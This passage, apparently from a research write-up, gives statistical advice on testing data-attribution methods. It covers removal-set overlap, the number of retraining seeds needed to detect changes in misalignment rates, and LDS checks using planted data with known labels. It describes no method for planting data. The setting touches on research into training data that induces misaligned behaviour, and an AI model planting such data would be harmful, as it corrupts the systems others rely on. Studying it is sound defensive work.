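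Checking how much the removal sets overlap before retraining may make some runs unnecessary. If attribution and representation similarity share 95% of their top-ranked examples, removing either set will probably have about the same effect, so the comparison can't show an advantage for attribution. Using fewer seeds is a worse way to save compute. If misalignment rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 2.4 points with three runs per condition and 1.2 with twelve. A true five-point drop would be hard to distinguish from noise with three runs but clear with twelve.

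The tester should compute the retraining metric on the same scores used to choose the examples for removal. In the *dattri* experiments, LDS and the label test were computed on different scores. The measured behavior also needs to vary enough between subsets for good scores to predict the differences. Where the source is known, as with planted data, the tester can check this by computing the LDS of the true labels. If that is also near zero, the tester should try smaller subsets or average more runs before blaming the attribution method.
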